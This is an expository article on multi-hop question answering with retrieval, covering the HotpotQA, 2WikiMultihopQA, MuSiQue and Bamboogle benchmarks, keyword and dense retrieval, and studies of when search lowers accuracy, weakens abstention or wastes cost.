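# Multi-hop question answering with retrieval: how distractors and outdated evidence can make search hurt

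## Multi-hop questions, the four benchmarks and how systems search

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions that depend on facts from two or more documents. Researchers use it to test language models, mostly with questions about Wikipedia. A model can try to answer from memory alone (closed-book), or it can first search a collection of documents and answer with the results in its context. Search usually helps, but sometimes a model that would have been right from memory gives a wrong answer after reading what it found.

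*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) works through the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster. Searching with this question finds the ride's Wikipedia article, which doesn't give the country of manufacture but leads to the manufacturer, Mack Rides. A second search, for the home country of Mack Rides, finds a passage about the company that gives the answer, Germany. The second query depends on the result of the first search because the question doesn't mention Mack Rides.

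Each of those two steps is a hop, though the term's meaning varies across the field. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) note in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* that in some tasks a hop goes from one document to another, and in others from one section of a long document to the next. On the benchmarks below, a hop needs one fact, usually from one document. The retriever is the component that picks passages from the collection in response to a query, and the reader is the language model that answers with those passages in its context.

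### Bridge and comparison questions

Mack Rides is a bridge entity, a term from *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). It connects the two passages, but the question doesn't name it. A question with a bridge entity is a bridge question. A comparison question names both of its subjects, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" It also needs facts from two articles, but neither search depends on the other, so *ParallelSearch* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to send both queries at once. This doesn't help with a bridge question, because the second query can't be written until the first search finds the bridge entity.

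Some questions fit neither type. To answer "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?", a system has to find the one person who has both properties. Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of their questions by hand. They found 42 that relied on a bridge entity, like the Lost Gravity question, 27 comparisons and 15 that combined properties, like the Pirates question. Another six needed only one passage.

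### Scoring an answer

All four benchmarks have short reference answers, such as a name, a date, or a yes or no. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference after light normalisation, which typically means lower-casing and dropping punctuation and articles. Some benchmarks also list accepted variants. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for instance, scores MuSiQue by exact match against the official list of accepted answers.

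F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let P be the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, give the example of "President Barack Obama" and "Barack Obama". If the shorter form is the reference, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, while exact match is 0. On multi-hop questions, F1 can also give a wrong answer a high score. One question in 2WikiMultihopQA asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, and the answer is John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter. A system that stops one hop short and names the father, John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, matches five of the six words in the reference and scores 0.83.

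A judge model is a second language model that is given the question, the reference and the system's answer, and is used to check whether the two answers mean the same thing. It can accept "UK" for "United Kingdom" even when no list of variants includes it, and reject the wrong Earl. Its verdicts depend on the model and its instructions, so scores from different judges are not strictly comparable. Under exact match, an abstention such as "this cannot be determined" normally scores zero, the same as a confident wrong name.

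### The four benchmarks

HotpotQA is the oldest of the four. Yang and colleagues took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles from an October 2017 snapshot and showed crowd workers pairs in which one paragraph linked to the other's article. The workers wrote questions that needed both paragraphs and marked the sentences that supported the answer. For comparison questions, the pairs came from 42 lists of similar things, such as the world's highest mountains. This produced about 113,000 questions. For the development and test sets, the team kept only questions that its baseline model could not answer correctly with high confidence.

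The benchmark has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives the two gold passages that the question writer saw and eight distractors, which are passages that do not help. Yang and colleagues picked the distractors by tf-idf, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. In the full-wiki setting, the system has to find its own passages among the opening paragraphs of more than five million articles. The baseline's F1 on bridge questions fell from 59 in the distractor setting to 30 in the full-wiki setting. On comparison questions it fell only from 55 to 51, since these questions contain both names and a system can look up each one.

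Many questions in the distractor setting can be answered without connecting two paragraphs. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that scored each paragraph separately and so could never connect two of them. It reached 67 F1, close to the best systems of the time. One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a system can answer without finding out what the reserve protects. Min and colleagues checked 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed both hops. Another 35 could be answered in one hop because the distractors were too weak, as in the animal example; 26 because part of the question was enough to identify the answer; and 8 because they had only one hop to begin with. The single-paragraph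 model did little better than chance on most comparison questions.

Searching all of Wikipedia partly fixes this problem, because Wikipedia covers many animals. It doesn't help with the 26 questions that have redundant clues, because one passage can answer each of them regardless of what else the system retrieves.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions were generated from templates rather than written by crowd workers. The facts come from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, relation and object. Two facts that share an entity form a chain. For example, Summit Entertainment distributed *La La Land* and Bernd Eichinger founded Summit Entertainment, so a template turns the pair into a question about who founded the film's distributor. For some pairs,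 one of 28 logical rules merges the two relations into one. The father of someone's mother, for instance, becomes their maternal grandfather, and the resulting question doesn't reveal that there is a bridge. The dataset also includes comparison questions and bridge-comparison questions, such as "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?", which require four passages.

Ho and colleagues kept a bridge question only if the first article named the bridge entity without containing the answer. Each of the 192,606 questions comes with ten passages. The distractors resemble the question in wording and match the gold passages in entity type, to stop systems from answering by picking the only entity of the right type. The question templates still make some answers easy to guess, since Zhao and colleagues found that 31% of the answers are yes or no.

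MuSiQue is the most deliberate attempt to prevent shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues reason that if a model gets each hop right with probability p, it will get through all k hops with probability at most pᵏ. If it can instead get the last hop right without the earlier answers, with probability r, that shortcut is equally likely to succeed however many hops there are. With p = 0.8 and four hops, the full route succeeds at most 41% of the time, so a shortcut that succeeds half the time works better. The team therefore wanted questions for which r is far below p and also below pᵏ.

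MuSiQue combines single-hop questions from five existing datasets into multi-hop ones. Two questions could be joined if the answer to one was a named entity mentioned in the other. Pairs were discarded if trained models did too well on the first question without any passage, or on the second with the linking name masked. Crowd workers then rewrote the remaining chains, of two to four hops, as single questions. Each question comes with 20 passages. The distractors are drawn from the same pool as the gold passages of other questions, so models can't identify them by style. Many are similar enough to the question to suggest a wrong answer. Each question also has an unanswerable version with the same wording, whose passages lack the answer to one of the hops, so the correct response is to abstain. Evaluations often use only the answerable half, whose development set has 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop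 and 405 four-hop questions.

Hardly anybody would ask some of the longer multi-hop questions. To answer one of them, a system must work out who brought Louis XVI style to the court (Marie Antoinette), who her mother was (Maria Theresa), where her mother died (Vienna) and when Napoleon occupied that city (1805). *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) calls many of the three- and four-hop questions unnatural and hard even for people to understand, and uses only the two-hop ones.

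To compare the three benchmarks, Trivedi and colleagues trained models on about 20,000 questions from each, with part of the input missing. These models could not do the intended reasoning, so their scores come from shortcuts. The last row gives the score of human annotators who saw the full input.

| What the answerer sees (F1) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and one passage | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
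| The passages without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| The question without the passages | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| People, with everything | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

A model that never read the question earned half the credit on 2WikiMultihopQA (50.1) and picked out the gold passages with an F1 of 92, so the gold passages evidently differ from the distractors in ways unrelated to the question. A high score on HotpotQA or 2WikiMultihopQA with the supplied passages is therefore weak evidence that a model made both hops. A high score on MuSiQue is better evidence, though the 32 there is still well above zero.

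Bamboogle is a set of 125 two-hop questions written by hand. Ofir Press and colleagues made it to study what they called the compositionality gap, the cases in which a model knows both facts but still gets the combined question wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) finds the same gap in newer models on a larger set of tasks. According to Zhao and colleagues, Bamboogle's writers opened random Wikipedia articles and joined two unrelated facts about the subject. For example, Voyager 2 was the first probe to approach Uranus, and it launched on a Titan IIIE rocket, so they asked "What rocket was the first spacecraft that ever approached Uranus launched on?" They then entered each question into an internet search engine and kept it only if the highlighted answer at the top of the results was wrong.

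That filter excludes questions that a single search could answer, and writing the questions by hand avoids the regular patterns of templates. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* adds that the questions had not appeared on the web before. They have been public since 2022, however, so for a current model with a live search engine, it is not safe to assume that the questions are new or that a single search won't return the answer. Bamboogle supplies no passages, so each system uses its own collection; Zhao and colleagues use a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia. The benchmark is also so small that each question is worth 0.8 of a percentage point, and a difference of two or three points between systems may be noise.

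### Keyword and dense retrieval

BM25, the standard keyword method, dates from work in the 1980s and 1990s and still serves as the default in many experiments. It gives a passage p a score for a query q by adding up a contribution from each query word w:

score(q, p) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w, p) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(w, p) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |p| / L) ]

Here f(w, p) is the number of times the word w occurs in passage p, |p| is the passage's length and L is the average passage length. IDF(w) is larger for words that occur in fewer passages, so "Gravity" counts for more than "country". The constant b sets how much long passages are penalized, and k₁ sets how quickly repeated occurrences stop adding to the score. With k₁ at 0.9, in a passage of average length, a second occurrence of a word adds about 30% to its contribution, and further repetition can't raise that contribution above 1.9 times that of a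 single occurrence. A passage that shares no words with the query scores zero, even if it is relevant.

Dense retrieval doesn't need a question and a passage to share words. For example, it can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage that uses only the word "villain". *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) trains two neural networks, one that turns a question into a vector of 768 numbers and one that does the same for a passage. The passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors. Training raises the score of the passage that answers a question and lowers the scores of others, including a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer. The system computes the passage vectors once, in advance, so it can search 21 million passages quickly. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries,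 at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer 78% of the time, against 59% for BM25. But BM25 did better on SQuAD, by 69% to 63%, where people wrote each question while looking at the passage and borrowed its words.

The people who wrote HotpotQA's questions also had the passages in view, and 2WikiMultihopQA's templates use entity names as they appear in Wikidata, which may be why BM25 still does fairly well on both. In *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering*, Jain and Garimella (2025) had retrievers rank the passages that come with each question and measured what share of the gold ones reached the top five. BM25 and the dense retriever Contriever scored about the same on HotpotQA (73% and 74%) and MuSiQue (44% and 43%). On 2WikiMultihopQA, BM25 found 68% and Contriever 41%, which is less than the half that picking five of the ten passages at random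 would find on average.

Neither method can do much about the later hops. Jain and Garimella point out that a passage can look useless until one has read the passage before it, and a retriever that sees only the question has not read that earlier passage. Min and colleagues saw this with the question about the reserve, which does not contain the word "bonobo". Their search failed to find the paragraph about bonobos. Retrieving more did not help much. With 500 paragraphs per question, their model scored 39 F1, and adding the two gold passages by hand raised the score to 53.

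### Three ways of searching

The simplest system searches once. It sends the question to the retriever, puts the top passages into the reader's context and returns the reader's answer. This may be enough for the question about Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, but it works for the Lost Gravity question only if the search happens to return a passage saying where Mack Rides is from, or if the reader can supply that fact without retrieval.

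Interleaved methods alternate between reasoning and searching. Self-Ask, developed by the group that made Bamboogle, prompts a model to break the question into follow-up questions. For the Uranus question, the model would first write a follow-up about which spacecraft got there first, send it to a search engine and get back "Voyager 2". It would then write a follow-up about the rocket that launched Voyager 2, and continue until no more follow-ups are needed and it can state a final answer. The original Self-Ask gets the intermediate answers from Google. *Graph Neural Network Enhanced Retrieval for Question Answering of LLMs* (2024) uses a version that adds the retrieved passages to the prompt and has the model answer each follow-up itself. Self-Ask needs no training, only a prompt with a few worked examples.

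IRCoT, the method of Khot and colleagues, uses the model's own reasoning as search queries instead of explicit sub-questions. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning sentence by sentence before answering. The system first retrieves a few paragraphs with the question as the query. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, for example that Mack Rides manufactured Lost Gravity, and the system uses that sentence as the next query. It adds the new paragraphs to the old ones and repeats the process until a sentence contains "answer is" or it has taken eight steps. A separate reader then answers from all the collected paragraphs, up to 15, including any irrelevant ones that early queries retrieved.

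With GPT-3 writing the sentences, IRCoT found more of the gold passages than a single search did, by 11 percentage points on HotpotQA, 23 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 12.5 on MuSiQue. The collections for 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue were small compared with the web, because Khot and colleagues built them from the passages supplied with the benchmarks.

A search agent has the most freedom, because it writes its own queries, reads the results and decides when to search again and when to answer. In 2025 several groups trained such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rewards only an exact match of the final answer. Neither it nor *ReSearch* (2025) gives the model examples of reasoning to imitate. Other designs also use the reward to shape how the agent searches. Zhao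 and colleagues add a bonus for splitting comparison questions into parallel queries and subtract from the reward whenever the agent answers without searching. The deduction is meant to discourage invented answers, but it is the same when the model's memory is correct.

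## What it means for search to hurt

Researchers who report that search hurts may mean any of four things. A model may score lower on average with search than without it (closed-book). It may get individual questions wrong with search that it got right closed-book, even while its average score rises. It may do worse with many retrieved passages than with few. Or it may answer unanswerable questions on which it would have abstained without search. Each of these can happen without the others. Most of the systems below, for example, gain on average from search but still get some questions wrong that they would have got right from memory.

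### Harmful flips and the average

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of retrieval turning a correct answer into a wrong one. From memory, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named Anne Boleyn as the second wife of Henry VIII. It then read a passage that confirmed this and went on to mention Jane Seymour and Anne of Cleves, and it changed its answer to Anne of Cleves. This is a harmful flip, in which a model is right closed-book but wrong after retrieval.

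An average gain can hide many harmful flips, which are questions a system answers correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues imagine two systems that each gain 3 points from retrieval. In the first, retrieval corrects 3% of the answers and spoils none. In the second, it corrects 13% and spoils 10%. Evaluators have to score every question with and without retrieval to tell the two systems apart.

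The link between flips and the average is simple arithmetic. Let a be the share of questions that the model answers correctly closed-book, g the share of its wrong answers that search corrects, and h the share of its right answers that search overturns. After search, the correct answers are the right ones that survive, a(1 − h), plus the wrong ones that search corrects, (1 − a)g. Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy:

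change = (1 − a)g − ah

Suppose search corrects half of a model's wrong answers (g = 0.5) and spoils a tenth of its right ones (h = 0.1). If the model's accuracy without search is a = 0.25, search adds 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5 points, and removes 0.25 × 0.1, or 2.5 points, for a gain of 35. If a = 0.9, search adds 5 points and removes 9, for a loss of 4. The rates are the same in both cases, but the second model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose. Search leaves accuracy unchanged when a = g / (g + h), which is about 83% here. At a = 0.9, search raises accuracy only if g is more than nine times h.

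The formula is simple arithmetic, so it holds for any system whose answers are scored as right or wrong, with abstentions counted as wrong. It predicts what would happen to a stronger model only if g and h stay fixed as a rises, and there are reasons to expect both to change. A stronger model may be better at ignoring a misleading passage, which lowers h, and better at using a good one, which raises g. But the questions it still gets wrong may be obscure ones for which the retriever finds nothing useful, which lowers g. The value of a also depends on the questions, so the same model may have few correct answers for search to overturn on MuSiQue but many on questions about well-known facts.

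### Measured values

Two studies report enough data to fill in the formula. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested small models on 1,000 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from Natural Questions. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues used 25,870 single-hop questions and had Llama 3.1 8B reconsider its closed-book answer after reading five passages. They report flips as shares of all questions, so g and h for Llama below are those shares divided by 1 − a and a, respectively. The last column gives the closed-book accuracy above which search would lower average accuracy if g and h stayed the same.

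| Model and retriever | a | g | h | Change (points) | Break-even a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, dense (Pandey) | 9.0% | 4.6% | 64.0% | −1.6 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, dense (Pandey) | 13.6% | 6.2% | 53.6% | −1.9 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dense (Pandey) | 18.5% | 8.0% | 51.2% | −3.0 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dense (Kashani Motlagh and colleagues) | 47.4% | 17.7% | 6.4% | +6.3 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 (Kashani Motlagh and colleagues) | 47.4% | 20.1% | 7.0% | +7.3 | 74% |
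| Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 and reranking (Kashani Motlagh and colleagues) | 47.4% | 25.5% | 6.5% | +10.4 | 80% |

The Qwen results show that g and h can't be treated as constants. In the larger models, search corrected a larger share of wrong answers and overturned a smaller share of right ones. It still hurt the 7B model more than the 1.5B model, because the 7B model answered twice as many questions correctly without search and so had more right answers to lose. Search can hurt even a weak model. The 7B model answered fewer than one in five questions correctly without search, but search corrected so few of the rest that the losses outweighed the gains.

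Pandey tested search under difficult conditions. The collection held about 2% of Wikipedia, and the dense retriever's top five passages contained the answer for only 16% of the questions. But better retrieval would have helped only to a limited extent. When Pandey put a passage containing the answer at the top, the 7B model corrected just 14.6% of its wrong answers and overturned 41.6% of its right ones, for a net gain of about 4 points. Exact-match scoring explains part of the low correction rate, which would rise to about 21% if right answers inside longer sentences counted. The prompt seems to explain less of the problem. In a smaller test, the 3B model scored 12.0% with the standard prompt, 12.5% when told to use the passages only if they helped, and 19.5% with no passages.

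Better retrieval, such as using a second model to rerank the passages that BM25 finds, raised the share of wrong answers Llama corrected (g) but barely changed the share of right answers it overturned (h). h was low partly because Llama saw its own closed-book answer next to the passages and was told to keep it unless they clearly supported another. When Llama answered from the dense retriever's passages without seeing its earlier answer, it corrected more of its wrong answers but scored only 49.1% overall, 1.7 points above closed-book, so it must have overturned at least 16% of its right answers. Most systems on the multi-hop benchmarks also answer without seeing a closed-book answer.

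When shown its own earlier answer, GPT-OSS-20B made harmful flips on 1.2% to 1.6% of all questions, compared with 3.1% to 3.3% for Llama. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports that the benefit of retrieval shrinks as models grow. An increase in *a* alone would produce that result, so the finding doesn't show whether *g* also falls.

### Flips that search did not cause

A model that samples its answers will sometimes be right on one run and wrong on the next, even on the same input. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether research ideas were new, with and without retrieval. Twenty-two of its verdicts were correct without retrieval and wrong with it, but each verdict combined three calls to the model, so some may have changed by chance. To find the changes that retrieval probably caused, the study looked only at ideas that the model judged correctly in all three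 calls without retrieval and wrongly in all three with it.

Another remedy is a control group. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced BM25 with newer retrievers on HotpotQA and examined questions for which the new retriever lost relevant passages that BM25 had found. With the dense retriever E5, the reader's answer went from right to wrong on 21% of these questions, against 1% in a control sample of the same size. With two other retrievers, the figures were 15% to 17%, against 6% to 7% in the controls. These experiments compare two retrievers rather than search with closed-book answers, but random changes in answers can inflate h too. They affect the average less, because running an unchanged system twice turns about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, and the two mostly cancel.

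### Three measures of robustness

In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Bloomberg and the University of Michigan computed three scores from comparisons of individual answers. They drew 500 questions from each of HotpotQA, Natural Questions and ASQA, whose answers combine information from several sources. They used BM25 and a dense retriever to find between 5 and 100 passages in a 2024 copy of Wikipedia, then gave the passages to 11 models in ranked, reversed or shuffled order. A judge model marked each answer right or wrong.

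The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the closed-book answer. With answers marked right or wrong, only a harmful flip counts against it, so

no-degradation rate = 1 − ah

averaged over the numbers of passages, orders and retrievers. A model that knows nothing closed-book gets a perfect score, because it has nothing to lose. With h = 0.1, the rate is 97.5% at a = 0.25 and 91% at a = 0.9. This is why Cao and colleagues found that larger models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones, as Llama 3.1 70B did against the 8B version. The lower score doesn't mean that the larger model is easier to mislead.

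Retrieval size robustness checks, for each number of passages above the smallest, whether the answer is at least as good as it was with every smaller number. A model that answers a question correctly with 5 passages but incorrectly with 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 fails all five checks for that question.

Retrieval order robustness measures how much the result depends on the order of the passages. For each question and number of passages, it is 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores across three orders of the same passages. If all three answers are right, or all three are wrong, the score is 1. If only one is right or only one is wrong, σ is 0.47 and the score is 0.06. An average of 0.9 therefore means that changing the order changed whether the answer was right in about 11% of cases.

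All 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues call these scores surprisingly high and conclude that developers need not worry much about whether to use retrieval. That conclusion is too reassuring for a model with high closed-book accuracy. Mistral-Large beat o3-mini closed-book, but with retrieval it fell below both o3-mini and its own closed-book score. Its no-degradation rate of 86% meant that it lost about 14% of the questions to harmful flips, more than retrieval corrected. The rate doesn't count corrections, so it can't show a net loss by itself.

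### More passages, lower accuracy

Most of the models in the Bloomberg study did better overall as the number of passages grew, though they got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly with fewer passages. In other experiments, extra passages lowered average accuracy. Oh and Thorne (2023), in *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, raised accuracy by 10% on two datasets by removing passages that misled the reader model, without changing the retriever or doing any training.

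Adding passages usually lengthens the input, and models may simply handle long inputs badly. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of passages from the effect of length on MuSiQue. They removed distractors in stages from each question's 20 passages, always keeping the gold passages, and each time lengthened the remaining passages with more text from their source Wikipedia articles. This kept the total length the same and the gold facts in roughly the same positions.

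With fewer passages, the scores of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 rose by up to 10%, while those of Qwen2 hardly changed. When Levy and colleagues used randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the larger models did better with more of them. The damage therefore depends on how closely the passages resemble the question, and adding passages is not harmful in itself. Without any passages, the same models had F1 scores between 0.01 and 0.05, so they had few correct answers that retrieval could turn into wrong ones, and harmful flips can explain little of the damage. The extra passages stopped the models from using evidence they had been given.

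The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the Bloomberg study, a longer list of passages was more likely to include the answer, which made up for the added distractors. Levy and colleagues always supplied the gold passages, so adding more could not supply any missing facts. Whether retrieving more passages helps a real system depends on how often the extra passages contain a missing fact.

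### Questions that have no answer

None of the measures so far gives a model credit for declining to answer, so accuracy can rise while a system becomes less likely to say that it doesn't know. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, and found that they abstained less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%.

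Much of the decline in abstentions was an improvement, because those questions have answers and accuracy rose overall. The decline does harm when a model gives a wrong answer where it would otherwise have abstained. Joren and colleagues found that when the passages lacked the necessary information, models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on multi-hop questions. MuSiQue's unanswerable versions can measure this directly. Trivedi and colleagues score the answerable and unanswerable versions of a question as a pair, and a model gets no credit for the pair if it misjudges whether the passages are sufficient in either version, so a system that always answers scores zero.

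MuSiQue's unanswerable questions have answers outside the supplied passages. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple and Duke University, 2026) includes questions that searching cannot settle. Half of its 1,188 questions ask about something nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The other half have answers and resemble the first half in topic and length. The study tested nine models on every question, with and without search, and a judge model counted a request for clarification or a clear statement of uncertainty as an abstention.

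Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions by 13.3 points, from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, it lowered the share of correct abstentions by 7 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. The study's summary gives these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, relative to the starting values. If a correct answer and a correct abstention count equally, search lowers the total only when more than about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable. For a user who would much rather hear "I don't know" than a false answer, that threshold is lower.

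One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the lost abstention, falling from 60.8% without search to 27.5% with it. The other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, though one of them, Kimi-K2, improved by half a point. The nine scores without search average 53.6%, not the published 54.7%, so the overall loss may be nearer 6 points than 7. Search still hurt the stronger models slightly, but their abstention was already poor without it. On questions with a missing detail, the nine models abstained only 28% of the time without search and 22% with it.

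### What the extra searches cost

Xie and colleagues define over-searching as continuing to search after it has stopped improving the results. To measure it, they divide the total cost of all questions by the number of correct responses, counting a correct abstention as correct. The cost of one question, in units of one generated token, is

cost = tokens generated + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

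A token is a word or part of a word. If a system writes 200 tokens, reads 4,000 and searches twice, the measure counts 200 + (4,000 × 0.25) + (2 × 500) = 2,200 tokens. If the system is right half the time, that comes to 4,400 tokens per correct response. The weights are supposed to reflect market prices, but at the prices Xie and colleagues quote ($5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million generated tokens), one search costs as much as generating about 8,300 tokens. The measure counts a search as only 500 tokens, so it understates the cost of searching.

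They also varied how many search turns OpenAI's o4-mini could take, from 0 to 19. Overall accuracy here is the average of the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Maximum search turns | Overall accuracy | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

The first search brought most of the gain in average accuracy. Between 3 and 19 turns, the cost nearly doubled and average accuracy fell by 0.8 points, or about ten questions, which is too few to tell a decline from a plateau. From 0 to 19 turns, the two halves of the average moved in opposite directions. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 62.5% to about 74%, while correct abstentions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%.

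In a separate check on six models, Xie and colleagues took the questions each model had handled correctly and cut its searches short to see how many it had needed. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question, but 0.36 would have been enough.

The retrieved text may explain why searching makes abstention harder. Of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% indicated that the question couldn't be answered. When all the relevant evidence indicated this, the six models abstained correctly 89% to 99% of the time. When all of it seemed to support an answer, they abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the questions themselves, since an obviously unanswerable question is easier to abstain on and also more likely to have a page explaining why it has no answer.

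## Accuracy with and without search on the four benchmarks

One round of search usually raises a small model's average accuracy on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, but often lowers it on 2WikiMultihopQA. Prompting the model to search several times gives mixed results, while training it to search usually brings large gains.

Many of the figures come from baselines that Jin and colleagues ran for comparison with their search agent, Search-R1. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Every search method queried the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia with the dense retriever E5 and received three passages per search. The table gives exact-match scores for the 7B model.

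| Method (7B model) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 |
| Chain of thought, no search | 9.2 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 23.2 |
| One search | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| IRCoT | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 22.4 |
| Search-o1 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 29.6 |
| R1, base | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 |
| R1, instruct | 23.7 | 29.2 | 7.2 | 29.3 |
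| Search-R1, base | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| Search-R1, instruct | 37.0 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 36.8 |

Search-o1 is a prompting method in which the model writes its own queries and condenses the documents it finds before it continues reasoning. R1 is a control for Search-R1, trained with reinforcement learning on the same questions but without a search engine. "Base" and "instruct" refer to the starting model before and after its developers tuned it to follow instructions. The first five rows use the instruct model.

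A single search raised the score on HotpotQA from 18.3 to 29.9. It helped more on single-hop benchmarks such as PopQA, where the score rose from 14.0 to 39.2. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it lowered the score from 25.0 to 23.5, and the two untrained methods that search repeatedly scored lower still, 17.6 for Search-o1 and 14.9 for IRCoT. IRCoT also scored 13.3 on HotpotQA, less than half the score with a single search.

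The 14B model lost much more on 2WikiMultihopQA, falling from 25.3 to 16.0 after one search. Search must have turned at least 37% of its right answers wrong (9.3 of 25.3 points), and more if it also corrected any wrong ones. All three sizes scored between 24.4 and 25.3 without search, so a higher starting score doesn't explain the 14B model's larger loss.

On Bamboogle, the 7B model scored 23.2 with chain of thought and 20.8 with one search. Search is probably not the only difference between these methods, because a one-search baseline normally answers without written reasoning. One search scored 8.8 points higher than a direct answer. Search-o1 scored 6.4 points higher than chain of thought, and IRCoT scored 0.8 points lower, a difference of one question. The 14B model scored 43.2 with chain of thought, 19.2 with one search and 16.0 with a direct answer, so most of the 24-point gap between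 chain of thought and one search comes from reasoning.

### Training a model to search

Search-R1 may take at most four actions per question, such as a search or a final answer. Its reinforcement learning maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Its weight, β, is only 0.001.

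Jin and colleagues apply this training only to the words the model wrote itself. Without that restriction, the training would also train the model to produce the text of the passages it had read. When they removed the restriction, the 7B base model scored 32.1 instead of 38.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and 10.8 instead of 19.6 on MuSiQue.

The training questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, so the other three benchmarks test whether the skill carries over to new kinds of question. It did on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the trained 7B agents scored 38.2 and 41.4, compared with 25.0 for answering directly. Some of this gain would have come without search, since the R1 control that started from the instruct model reached 29.2. For that model, training alone added about 4 points and search added another 12.

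In one published example, the question is where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The R1 model guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the perfume, found that the singer was Britney Spears, and looked up her birthplace. It then ran an unnecessary third search, on McComb, before answering McComb, Mississippi.

Training did not help every model. The 3B base agent answered 8.8% of Bamboogle correctly with search, against 22.4% for its R1 control, or 11 questions against 28. It also did slightly worse on MuSiQue (4.9% against 5.5%). The 3B instruct agent beat its control on all four benchmarks. The base agent's poor results may have been specific to one training run, because *R²-Searcher* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports 25.6% on Bamboogle for a 3B base model trained with the same method. At 14B, search added 14.4 points to the base model's score on 2WikiMultihopQA,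 but only 4 points, or five questions, on Bamboogle.

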